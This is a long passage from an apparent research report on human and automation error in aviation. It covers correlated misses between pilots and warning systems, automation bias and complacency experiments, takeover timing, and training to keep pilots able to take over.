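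Cummings argues in IEEE Spectrum that human error moves "from the end of a chain of events to the beginning", into the coding of the machine. Supporters of self-driving cars often cite a US government figure that drivers cause 94 per cent of crashes, but the agency that produced it had warned that the driver's error was only the last event in the chain and not necessarily the cause. In *Deploying AI*, Cummings extends the argument about coding errors to any algorithm that makes decisions. Lutat, a Boeing 777 pilot, applies it to the cockpit in *If You Believe the Hype, We Should All Be Looking for Work*.

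For learned systems, "coding" is too narrow a word, because people also choose and label the training examples and decide when the system needs retraining. Cummings points out that if a fleet of cars moves to a city with different buses, its bus detector may get worse even though nobody has changed the code. Cummings's evidence is mostly individual crashes, which show that faulty software can cause accidents but not that it causes as many as drivers did.

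Cummings's aviation example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software was conventional, not machine learning. Versions of the 737 had been flying for over fifty years, and Cummings says people assumed the new software didn't count as a new component. On NASA's nine-step scale of technical maturity, Cummings puts the airframe at 9 and the software at about 5 or 6.

Cummings considers latent errors like these "far harder to mitigate". *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) is more hopeful, arguing that organisations can identify latent conditions in advance, unlike active failures. These views can both be true, since organisations can find a gap in the training data before the first flight, but nothing draws attention to it until conditions expose it. Macrae observes in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* that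 researchers have done little systematic work on the social and organisational sources of such failures.

Human and machine errors are most alike when both come from a gap in training, because one decision can cause both. Suppose an airline believes a certain sensor never fails. It may leave that failure out of its pilots' training and then buy an assistant whose training data also omits it. Amoei and colleagues raise a similar concern about language models, which learn largely from text written by people and may absorb the same misleading rules of thumb that people use.

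### Where people and machines differ

Humans and machines can make errors in the same situations even when the causes differ. Fatigue is the most obvious difference. Amoei and colleagues cite a survey of 6,695 doctors in which those with burnout or fatigue were more likely to report a major error. Software doesn't get tired, but its accuracy can still vary with the time of day. Cummings notes that a self-driving car may behave differently on the same road as the angle of the sun changes. A tired pilot and a camera that works poorly in the dark would both be at their worst on a night approach.

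Speed helps when the machine is right, but it also means an error may take effect before anyone can respond. CSET lists fast-paced operation among the factors that make AI accidents more likely. A pilot has far more time to question a suggested airport than to question an automatic manoeuvre two seconds before a collision.

Machines of the same type also fail together. Cummings describes a driver who got stuck among 20 Cruise cars that had all lost contact with their control centre. If every aircraft in a fleet uses the same neural network, all of them could misidentify a new type of runway light on the same night. Pilots share manuals and training too, but they vary more. However, an airline can correct a neural network across the whole fleet with one update, whereas when a pilot learns from an error, only that pilot improves.

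People can improvise. Lutat says that well-trained crews land aircraft safely after rare or unique emergencies "all the time". Lutat is speaking as a captain and doesn't count the crews who failed, but the NASA review also found that crews often cope with malfunctions for which they have no checklist. Machines have sometimes been unable to take even simple alternative actions. In 2017 a truck backed slowly into a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas. The truck driver expected the shuttle to back up as well, but it couldn't reverse.

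Cummings wrote in 2021 that working out alternative plans would stay beyond machine learning for the foreseeable future. General-purpose models can now do it. Developers still have to show that a model can do it reliably, within seconds, with an aircraft's real instruments and faults.

Accountability differs as well. After an error, a pilot can explain what they believed, retrain, or lose their licence. None of this works on a network, so responsibility falls on the people who built, approved or supervised it, and they may blame each other. When self-driving cars braked for no reason and other cars hit them from behind, experts at first blamed the drivers behind for following too closely. Amoei and colleagues recommend that hospitals name the people who can pause an AI tool, and an airline could do the same.

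### How often both miss the same hazard

Suppose a pilot misses 1 hazard in 100 and a warning system misses 1 in 1,000. If the misses are independent, we can multiply the two rates, and 1 hazard in 100,000 gets past both.

Now suppose that all the misses fall in the hardest tenth of cases. If the overall rates stay the same, the pilot misses 1 in 10 of those cases and the system misses 1 in 100. If the misses are independent within the hardest tenth, 1 in 1,000 of the hard cases is missed by both, which is 1 in 10,000 of all cases.

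| Cases | Pilot misses | System misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest tenth | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other nine tenths | None | None | None |
| All cases | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The pair now fails ten times as often, even though neither the pilot nor the system has become less reliable. If all the misses fell in the hardest hundredth of cases, the pilot would miss every one of those cases, and the pair would miss 1 hazard in 1,000, the same as the system alone.

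Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, give the general formula, which assumes that the person and the machine examine each case separately:

P(both miss) = P(person misses) × P(machine misses) + covariance

The covariance measures whether the cases that are harder for the person also tend to be harder for the machine. In the example it is 9 in 100,000. If it is zero, the misses are independent. If it is negative, because each does well where the other does badly, both miss the same case less often than they would if their misses were independent.

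Eckhardt and Lee developed the theory for software in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software* (1985). Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues applied it to a nuclear reactor's protection system in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (2004). They point out that claiming that two checkers fail independently essentially means claiming that, for at least one of them, every case is equally difficult. This is unlikely to be true of a pilot or a camera.

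Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple missile-defence problem, without discussing it with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran a million tests on each program. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with the roughly 127 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent.

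About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, several programmers had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one forgot the same case. These were short programs, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and the comparison was only between people. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini conclude from the wider literature, in *Modelling software design diversity*, that using different versions improves reliability, but that researchers disagree about how much.

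In medicine, *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared five language models with doctors on 2,133 written cases. Individual doctors listed the correct diagnosis 51 per cent of the time overall, but only 30 to 38 per cent of the time in the cases a model missed, depending on the model. Cases that were hard for the models therefore tended to be hard for doctors too, though doctors still diagnosed some of them correctly. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often than a model and a doctor did, so a second model may add less protection than a person.

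Those models date from 2023 and 2024. In the 2026 comparison on rare diseases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed four cases, and most doctors in both groups missed all four. The model was right in 13 cases that both groups mostly missed. Four misses are too few to establish a pattern, but they show how a model can improve until people can't catch its remaining errors either.

Radpour argues that we should judge an AI system by how much it improves the reliability of the person and the AI together, and gives the example of a person who finds 80 per cent of hazards and an AI that finds 70 per cent. In Radpour's table, 6 per cent of hazards get past both, which is 20 per cent times 30 per cent and assumes that their errors are independent. If all the misses fell in the harder half of the cases, and were independent within that half, 12 per cent would get past both. Radpour warns about correlated errors,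 but the table leaves them out.

Radpour draws on Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) objects that this model treats failures as random, when the structure of the system determines where they occur.

Airlines could measure the overlap between human and machine errors. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals record a doctor's unaided judgement, run the model on the same cases, and count how often both are wrong. They suggest that this rate should be at most 1.2 times what it would be if the errors were independent. Small audits leave so much uncertainty that, in their worked example, a doctor and model with independent errors would pass only 3 per cent of audits with 1,000 cases, compared with 60 per cent of audits with 20,000.

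Aviation's much lower failure rates make the problem worse. At a joint failure rate of 1 in 100,000, an airline would need a million hazards with known right answers to expect even ten joint failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent for software with extremely low failure rates.

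### Choosing a checking partner

Strigini and colleagues studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. They point out that a program could be very useful if it was especially good at detecting the cancers that are hardest for doctors to spot, even if much worse at detecting the others. The same reasoning applies to a cockpit warning system.

The pilot in the example misses 1 in 10 of the hard hazards and none of the easy ones. System A, the one in the table, misses 1 hazard in 1,000. System B misses only 1 in 1,000 of the hard hazards but 1 in 100 of the easy ones, or about 1 in 110 overall. B alone misses about nine times as many hazards as A alone, but the pilot and B together miss only 1 in 100,000, a tenth as many as the pilot and A together.

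An airline that compared the systems by accuracy alone would buy A. To choose well, it needs to know which hazards its pilots miss. It can also look at the kinds of errors each system makes. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026) distinguishes human-like errors from errors that a person would rarely make. An attentive pilot is more likely to catch the second kind, such as a camera network mistaking a motorway for a runway.

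The benefit can also be lost when one partner sees the other's answer before giving its own. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a model gave every diagnosis on the doctor's list in 48 per cent of sampled cases when it answered after the doctor, but in 3 per cent when it answered first. An assistant that receives the pilot's choice of airport before making its own may therefore be a weak check on that choice. People, in turn, can show automation bias, which means following a machine's advice when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

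System B's advantage depends on the pilot catching every easy hazard. If having the system made the pilot miss 1 easy hazard in 100, the pilot and B would together miss 1 hazard in 10,000, the same as the pilot and A.

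## Experiments on people who supervise automation

Psychologists can test whether people become less careful once they have a machine to rely on. They put someone in a simulator with an automated aid, make the aid fail without warning, and compare that person with people who had less help or none. Researchers have run such experiments for more than 40 years, mostly with students and occasionally with pilots and controllers.

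### Taking over after a failure

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. They varied how much control the person kept. When the expert system failed and people had to decide alone, slower decisions were associated with poorer situation awareness. People who had kept more control lost less awareness.

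Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone reading a recommended route can skip facts about it that they would have to consider if they worked out the route themselves.

The participants had no other task to distract them, so the experiment probably isolates this effect well. We can't infer much from it about the consequences in flight, because the effect was slower decisions, and a delay of a few seconds matters little in cruise but a great deal just before landing.

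Endsley later warned that people can't tell when they have lost track of a situation, based partly on a meta-analysis of 37 studies. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* reports that the meta-analysis found very little correlation between how aware people thought they were and how aware objective tests showed them to be.

### Complacency

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first evidence that complacency harms performance. In two experiments, a total of 40 people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer over four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed.

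For some participants, the automated routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with a constant routine were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than those whose routine kept changing. The constant group included participants whose routine was always poor, so consistent performance may be enough to make people stop checking an aid, even one that isn't very good.

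When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automated routine was. This seems to conflict with Bainbridge's claim that nobody can watch a quiet display for more than about half an hour, although this display wasn't especially quiet, because malfunctions kept occurring. The result suggests that people neglect automation mainly when they have other tasks, which pilots nearly always have.

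"Complacency" may be an unfair word for this. This report uses it to mean checking a machine less often than its real reliability warrants, but the researchers measured missed failures, not whether people checked too little. Someone with three tasks, one of them handled by an automated routine that catches most malfunctions, may be right to spend most of their attention on the other two, even though they will miss some failures.

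### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias can lead to errors of omission and errors of commission. A pilot makes an error of omission if a warning system fails to report a fault and the pilot doesn't notice it on the instruments. A pilot makes an error of commission if the system falsely reports an engine fire and the pilot shuts down the healthy engine without checking the other instruments.

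*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students with and without an automated aid. Linda Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, gives the fullest figures. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed a button when they passed points on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

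The aid worked properly on 88 of the 100 events, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The table shows the average number of correct responses.

| Type of event | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid worked (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid failed to announce the event (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction (6) | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All events (100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

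Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 per cent for students without one. They also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, even though a reliable gauge or map was on the same screen. The "about 6" is inferred from the entries in the last column, since students without an aid had no wrong instruction to follow.

The students with the aid did better over all 100 events, and the unaided students did better only when the aid failed. The published abstract nonetheless emphasises that the unaided students did better, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the gap "should set off alarm bells" about cockpit design.

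Which result matters more depends on how harmful each kind of miss is. The aid led to about 11 more correct responses when it worked and about six fewer when it failed, so it did net harm if a miss during a failure was more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary miss. If the aid had failed on one event in 1,000 instead of 12 in 100, and people had reacted to each failure as these students did, a miss during a failure would have to be about 250 times as harmful for the aid to do net harm. That could be true in aviation, where an ordinary miss may delay a radio call but a miss during a failure may cause a crash. People might also check a more reliable aid even less, which would lower the threshold.

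The students guessed that the aid announced 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent, so a belief that it was nearly perfect doesn't explain these errors. Students who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for errors of omission and 0.66 for errors of commission. These are only correlations among about 40 people, but they suggest that telling operators a system is imperfect won't be enough to make them check it.

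Professional pilots make these errors too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which show flight information on computer screens, fly scenarios with opportunities for both kinds of error. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other information, and they made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so an airline can't assume that making its pilots feel accountable would reduce errors.

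Airliners have a second pilot partly to catch the first one's mistakes. To test whether a second person helps, Skitka had 144 students work alone or in pairs with the same kind of aid. The students averaged 1.85 errors of omission and 3.25 errors of commission out of six opportunities for each, and the pairs did no better than those working alone. A parallel study at NASA also found automation bias in two-pilot crews, although it had no solo pilots for comparison.

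The student result is weak evidence against the airline practice because the "co-pilots" were solving multiplication problems while they monitored and had not practised dividing the work as an airline crew does. Still, both members of a pair relied on the same aid, so their errors may not have been independent, as with any two checkers who share a source of information.

### Controllers with an unreliable aid

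*Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) tested experienced, fully qualified controllers, who had professional skills that the students in Chicago lacked. In a simulation of "free flight", a proposed arrangement in which pilots share responsibility for keeping aircraft apart, the controllers had an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft.

In one experiment, a reliable aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload. In the other, the aid was inaccurate, and the controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without an aid.

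This is the right comparison for deciding whether to give controllers such an aid, because it tested professionals on a task close to their own, with the aid both working and failing. The failure result comes from one staged conflict, so it shows that experienced controllers can miss a conflict they would otherwise have caught, but not how often they would do so across the range of conflicts in real traffic.

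### When most alerts are false

An aid can also fail by warning about conflicts that aren't there. Suppose a system checks pairs of aircraft, and one check in 1,000 involves a real conflict. The system detects 99 per cent of real conflicts and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless checks. In 100,000 checks, we would expect the following.

| | Real conflict | No conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
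| Alert | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| No alert | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts are real, which is about 9 per cent. The same calculation as a formula is:

P(real, given an alert) = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

The share is low because harmless checks outnumber real conflicts by 999 to one, so even a small error rate on them produces many false alerts. The share would be lower still in safer airspace. If only one check in 10,000 involved a real conflict, about 1 per cent of alerts would be real. Engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.1 per cent, without missing more conflicts, to make half the alerts real in the original example.

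A controller who uses this system learns that about ten alerts in 11 are false. The controller may then reasonably finish the current radio call or look for other evidence before turning an aircraft. Acting on every alert would mean about ten unnecessary interventions for each necessary one, and an unnecessary turn can create a new conflict. But the real alert looks and sounds like the false ones, so the controller will be slow to act on it too. If controllers ignored one alert in ten, regardless of whether it was real, they would miss about ten of the 99 real warnings.

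People who use the same system also learn to rely on the absence of an alert. When it gives no alert, there is a real conflict only about once in 99,000 checks. From experience, a controller could therefore reasonably become sceptical of the alerts and also stop looking for conflicts when no alert appears. A conflict that the system misses is the worst case, because the controller has had almost no reason to expect it.

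Real alerts are less clear-cut than this. A controller may regard an alert as a nuisance even when the aircraft really are converging, because the controller has already told one of them to turn. Designers can also use "likelihood" alerts, which distinguish probable conflicts from possible ones. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a paper on displays that warn pilots of other aircraft, calls for more research on whether likelihood alerts help.

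### Does more automation make failures worse?

Most of these experiments compared having an aid with not having one, but designers usually have to choose how much to automate. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of a given step or took on a later one, such as choosing an action as well as interpreting the situation.

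Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by automation and by score, and used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings matched. Tau is 1 if more automation always goes with a higher score, −1 if it always goes with a lower one, and 0 if there is no pattern.

| Outcome | Average tau |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
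| Performance after the automation broke down | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by operators | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

In the meta-analysis, more automation tended to help in normal conditions but to make people worse at taking over. The researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall further. Endsley and Kiris had suggested that a medium level of automation might avoid the problem, but the researchers found no level that gave the benefits without some loss in people's ability to take over.

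The evidence that automation makes people worse at returning to manual control is much thinner than the evidence that it improves normal performance. Sixteen experiments measured normal performance, but only nine measured performance after a return to manual control. More automation made that performance worse in five of the nine, had essentially no relation to it in three, and improved it in one. The results for situation awareness were also mixed. For example, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) compared levels of automation on a changing control task and found that more automation went with better awareness and higher workload.

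The meta-analysis also concluded that the harm is greatest when automation starts choosing the action. In six experiments that compared automation with and without this step, tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This would be the most useful result for a designer, since it suggests that a diversion assistant should assess the airports but let the pilot choose. However, going by the results listed for each experiment, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them co-wrote the meta-analysis. The idea is plausible, because choosing an action forces a person to think about the situation, but two experiments from one group don't establish it.

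Jamieson and Skraaning object to using results like these to predict what will happen in complex workplaces. They argue that a complex system differs in kind from a simple one and behaves in ways nobody can deduce from experiments on its parts. They would rather study complex settings directly and draw design principles from the findings.

Their objection has some support in the meta-analysis. Three of the 18 experiments used experts in realistic simulations. One of these, Metzger and Parasuraman's study of controllers, scored zero on all six measures, even though the controllers had done worse with the inaccurate aid on one conflict. The meta-analysis found no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but it included so few experts that it could easily have missed a difference. The trade-off probably exists, but its size for a trained crew in a modern cockpit is still unknown.

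### What students can tell us about professionals

Experiments on students may overstate automation bias because little depends on the participants' answers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) examined experiments in which people received recommendations from AI. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who earn more by finishing quickly. These workers did tasks they knew little about, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks close to their real work.

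This is a serious reason to doubt that the Chicago results apply to airline crews. But the survey mostly covers other fields, and its studies differed in difficulty as well as in who took part, so expertise may not explain the whole difference. Mosier and colleagues also found errors among pilots, and Metzger and Parasuraman found an error among controllers.

Recent experiments haven't settled the question. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) reports an air traffic control simulation with 204 undergraduates at the University of Western Australia, half assigned to a lower degree of automation and half to a higher one. Students could earn bonuses of 5 to 20 Australian dollars for good performance, which gave them some reason to check the machine. That makes the design stronger than one with nothing at stake, but the students still lacked a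 controller's years of practice.

*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (2026) used a more realistic setting, an en-route sector from the simulator at ENAC, France's civil aviation university. Participants handled more than 15 aircraft at a time, with up to three conflicts to solve at once. They worked for eight minutes with advanced automation, then eight with the tools controllers use today, then eight with advanced automation that malfunctioned. Because the phases came in that order, tiredness or practice could explain part of any difference between them. The malfunctions also began only 16 minutes into the session.

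Real shifts are much longer. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (2026), a systematic review, notes that controllers' shifts regularly exceed six hours. It reports that lapses of attention, including slower responses when automation handles routine tasks, appear consistently in incident and accident records. We can't calculate the rate of such lapses from those records, because they don't cover the hours in which controllers noticed everything.

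Observers in real cockpits can count lapses that caused no incident. Berman and Dismukes (2010) recorded 899 deviations from procedure on 60 airline flights, about 15 per flight, and 391 involved monitoring. On one flight, the first officer forgot to set the pressurisation system. The crew then went through two checklists that included verifying that panel, and missed the wrong setting both times. Some of the 899 deviations weren't really errors, and few of them show how a crew would respond to failing automation. But they do show that professional training doesn't make monitoring reliable, even with an observer in the cockpit.

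These experiments differ from real flying most in how often the automation fails. In Skitka's experiment with 80 students, the aid failed 12 times in 67 minutes, whereas a pilot might go a career without meeting a serious failure of a particular system. Frequent failures should keep people on their guard, so in this respect the experiments probably understate how often people miss them. The lack of professional training and real danger has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The experiments are therefore better at showing that a design changes people's behaviour than at predicting how often a crew will miss a failure.

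Researchers could solve this by using professional pilots and making failures rare, but the experiment would then be very inefficient. Only the first failure is a real surprise, so each pilot provides one useful result. If 20 pilots all handled it correctly, the true rate at which pilots mishandle it could still be as high as 14 per cent, using the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. To show that pilots mishandle it less than one time in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 pilots, all of whom handled it correctly.

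Researchers can instead measure attention without staging a failure. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) looks for signs of disengagement in people's eye movements during a supervisory task. Such a measure could provide data from every minute of an uneventful flight, but researchers would still have to show that the pilots it flags are the ones who miss failures.

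## Experiments on keeping operators able to take over

Researchers have more often measured how badly people take over from failed automation than tested ways to help them. These include new kinds of training, different ways of dividing the work between people and automation, and better displays. None of them helps if the hazard leaves too little time to take over, so designers need to know how long a takeover takes.

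### Takeover time

An operator who takes over has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it. The aircraft then needs time to respond. The takeover succeeds only if

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) + t(aircraft responds) < t(hazard)

where t(hazard) runs from the start of the problem to the point at which nobody can fix it any more. A crew that needs 20 minutes to choose a diversion airport can still meet this condition if it has enough fuel.

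In *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020) simulated a much more urgent problem. Twenty-four airline pilots each flew a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft alone. On one take-off, a piece of cargo broke loose with a loud scraping noise and slid towards the tail, which pitched the nose up violently. A pilot who reacted too slowly could lose so much speed that even full elevator wouldn't bring the nose down. The researchers wanted pilots to keep the nose below 20 degrees or, if it rose higher, to bring it back down within 10 seconds.

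Half of the pilots had just learned a procedure for calming down after a shock. Of the 12 who hadn't, four kept the nose below 20 degrees, six recovered within 10 seconds, and two did neither. All 12 were flying by hand and knew that the experiment was about startling events. A pilot watching an autopilot would also have to realise that it couldn't handle the situation and take hold of the controls. If that took five of the 10 seconds, only five would remain for the recovery, and some of these pilots needed more than 10.

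The 10-second limit was a scoring rule, not the moment of a crash, and results from 12 pilots in an unfamiliar aircraft can't establish a failure rate for airliners. But the case shows why designers should look at the slow takeovers rather than the average. If takeovers average eight seconds but one in ten takes more than ten seconds, the pilot will take over too late one time in ten when a hazard allows only ten seconds.

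Startle may slow pilots' understanding and decisions. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) had 26 pilots sort spoken numbers into odd and even while they dealt with events such as a lightning strike or a false stall warning. Pilots who reported a stronger startle answered more slowly in the 28 seconds after an event. Surprise, a mismatch between the event and what pilots expected, was not linked to slower answers. Sorting numbers was only a side task, so the delay in flying the aircraft could be smaller.

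In air traffic control, a takeover involves at least two people, the controller and the pilot. The short-term conflict alert gives a controller up to two minutes' warning. Suppose two aircraft are converging at the same height, and the controller tells one to descend 1,000 feet, the usual vertical spacing. At 2,000 feet per minute, the descent takes 30 seconds. With a full two minutes' warning, that leaves 90 seconds for the controller to notice the alert, understand the conflict and radio an instruction, and for the pilot to read it back and start down. A controller who spends 20 seconds checking whether the alert is false still has time. If the alert sounds only 40 seconds ahead, 10 seconds are left for all of these steps, which is too short for the 20-second check alone.

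TCAS, the onboard collision warning system, typically issues an instruction to climb or descend 15 to 35 seconds before two aircraft are closest to each other, according to the FAA's booklet *Introduction to TCAS II*. By then a controller would have almost no chance of helping.

Human takeover can't be the safety barrier when the operator could plausibly need more time to take over than the hazard allows. In that case a machine has to act by itself, or the design has to prevent the hazard. Human takeover is also a poor barrier when the automation fails silently, because nothing limits how long the operator might take to notice.

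### Practice in flying by hand

Airlines can let pilots switch off the automation on ordinary flights or in a simulator. To use that practice well, airlines need to know which skills fade.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots flew with the autopilot, then by hand with a flight director (a display that shows how to move the controls), then by hand using only the basic instruments. Most handled the aircraft well. During the arrival they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude on 5 of 48 occasions, with or without the flight director. They did worse in the busy few minutes when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. They missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds without the flight director and 2 of 32 with it.

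The thinking that goes with flying by hand had declined more. When the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, only one of the 16 got through the arrival, approach and climb-away without an error. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six didn't fly the charted heading for the climb-away. Nearly all the pilots could still tune the equipment. The serious errors came from failing to check the chart, work out where they were, or decide what came next.

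The researchers also switched off the system that announces instrument failures and then introduced false airspeed readings. Every pilot said aloud that something was wrong, but 15 of the 16 followed the false readings until the stall warning activated. Eight of them triggered it at least four times before they resolved the problem. Pilots who said they had practised handling puzzling instrument readings at their airline did no better.

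Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots keep these mental skills if they follow along while the computer navigates. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the experiment made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. But people who are easily distracted might make more errors whether or not they follow along on ordinary flights. The study also had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so although some skills were weak, the results don't show that automation had weakened them. The second pilot in the simulator had instructions not to point anything out, so crews in service would catch some of these errors.

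Other research is less reassuring about pilots' hand-flying. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their precision better than total flying experience or time since flight school did. Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study of 30 airline pilots who rated their own instrument flying highly but flew five basic manoeuvres below the standard for a US airline licence.

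Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, so their results conflict with these less than they seem to. A pilot can be rusty by an examiner's standard and still keep the aircraft safe.

Practising manual flying adds to the crew's workload, and according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, restrictive airline policies and the fear of being flagged by flight-data monitoring discourage pilots from doing it. Casner and colleagues also found that much of the practice pilots get exercises the wrong skill. Eleven of their 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, which exercises the skill that lasts best, but none practised navigating by radio beacon without the computer's route. Pilots could exercise the skill that fades, even with the autopilot on, by working out the computer's next turn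 before it makes it. But Casner and colleagues doubt that people can be relied on to pay attention to a machine that seldom fails.

### Letting trainees see the machine fail

Instructors usually warn trainees that automation can fail, but they can also make it fail during training. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared the two approaches with 24 engineering students, who supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. The task was industrial process control, not air traffic control, but it was similar in that the students watched a system that mostly ran itself. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. All the students heard that the aid might fail. During training, it missed two of the ten faults for half of them and worked perfectly for the others.

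In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and silently missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 per cent failed to notice before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22 and 18 per cent. The first group had learned about as much from one real miss as the second had from its special training. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey likewise found in *Misuse of automation* that failures affect people more strongly than good experiences with an aid do.

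The training helped only with the kind of failure it contained. On the last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 per cent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, trainees who had instead seen wrong diagnoses during training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't watch the system more closely while the aid was silent.

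An instructor would therefore have to demonstrate each way a system can fail. That is feasible for an alarm that either sounds or doesn't, but much harder for a learned system, whose developers may not know all the ways it can go wrong.

A review of the field, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The 74 per cent who followed the wrong diagnosis are consistent with that conclusion. But reducing missed faults from 80 to 18 per cent is worthwhile even if some people still miss them. Students who had experienced misses did more checking, looking up about a third more information during quiet periods, and a busy controller may not have time for that. The students also took the test on the same day as the training, so the experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts.

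### Training for surprise and startle

Pilots in a simulator session often know which failure is coming. Landman and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that training should be less predictable. In their own experiment, 20 airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures for about half an hour in a simulated light aircraft. Ten knew in advance what would fail and repeated the same failure several times in a row. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and got the same kinds of failure in mixed order, with varying timing and wind.

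All the pilots then faced an engine that gradually lost power, followed by a rudder that stopped working properly. Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable training landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable training. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air.

This effect is very large, but it may not extend to handling surprise in general. The two groups did about equally well in a separate test with a faulty airspeed indicator, which neither had practised. The unpredictable training seems to have taught pilots how an aircraft behaves with uneven thrust, which they could apply in a new situation. The test also came straight after the practice. The unpredictable sessions took no more flying time, though pilots needed longer to identify the failures.

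Pilots can also be taught a routine for recovering from the shock itself. Landman and colleagues tested one in 2020 that has four steps: calm down, observe, outline the problem, and lead, which means making a plan and carrying it out. Pilots who learned it took 60 per cent of the safe decisions the researchers were looking for, such as flying higher to leave more margin, compared with 34 per cent in the other group. But they met 55 per cent of the criteria for immediate control of the aircraft, compared with 78 per cent in the other group.

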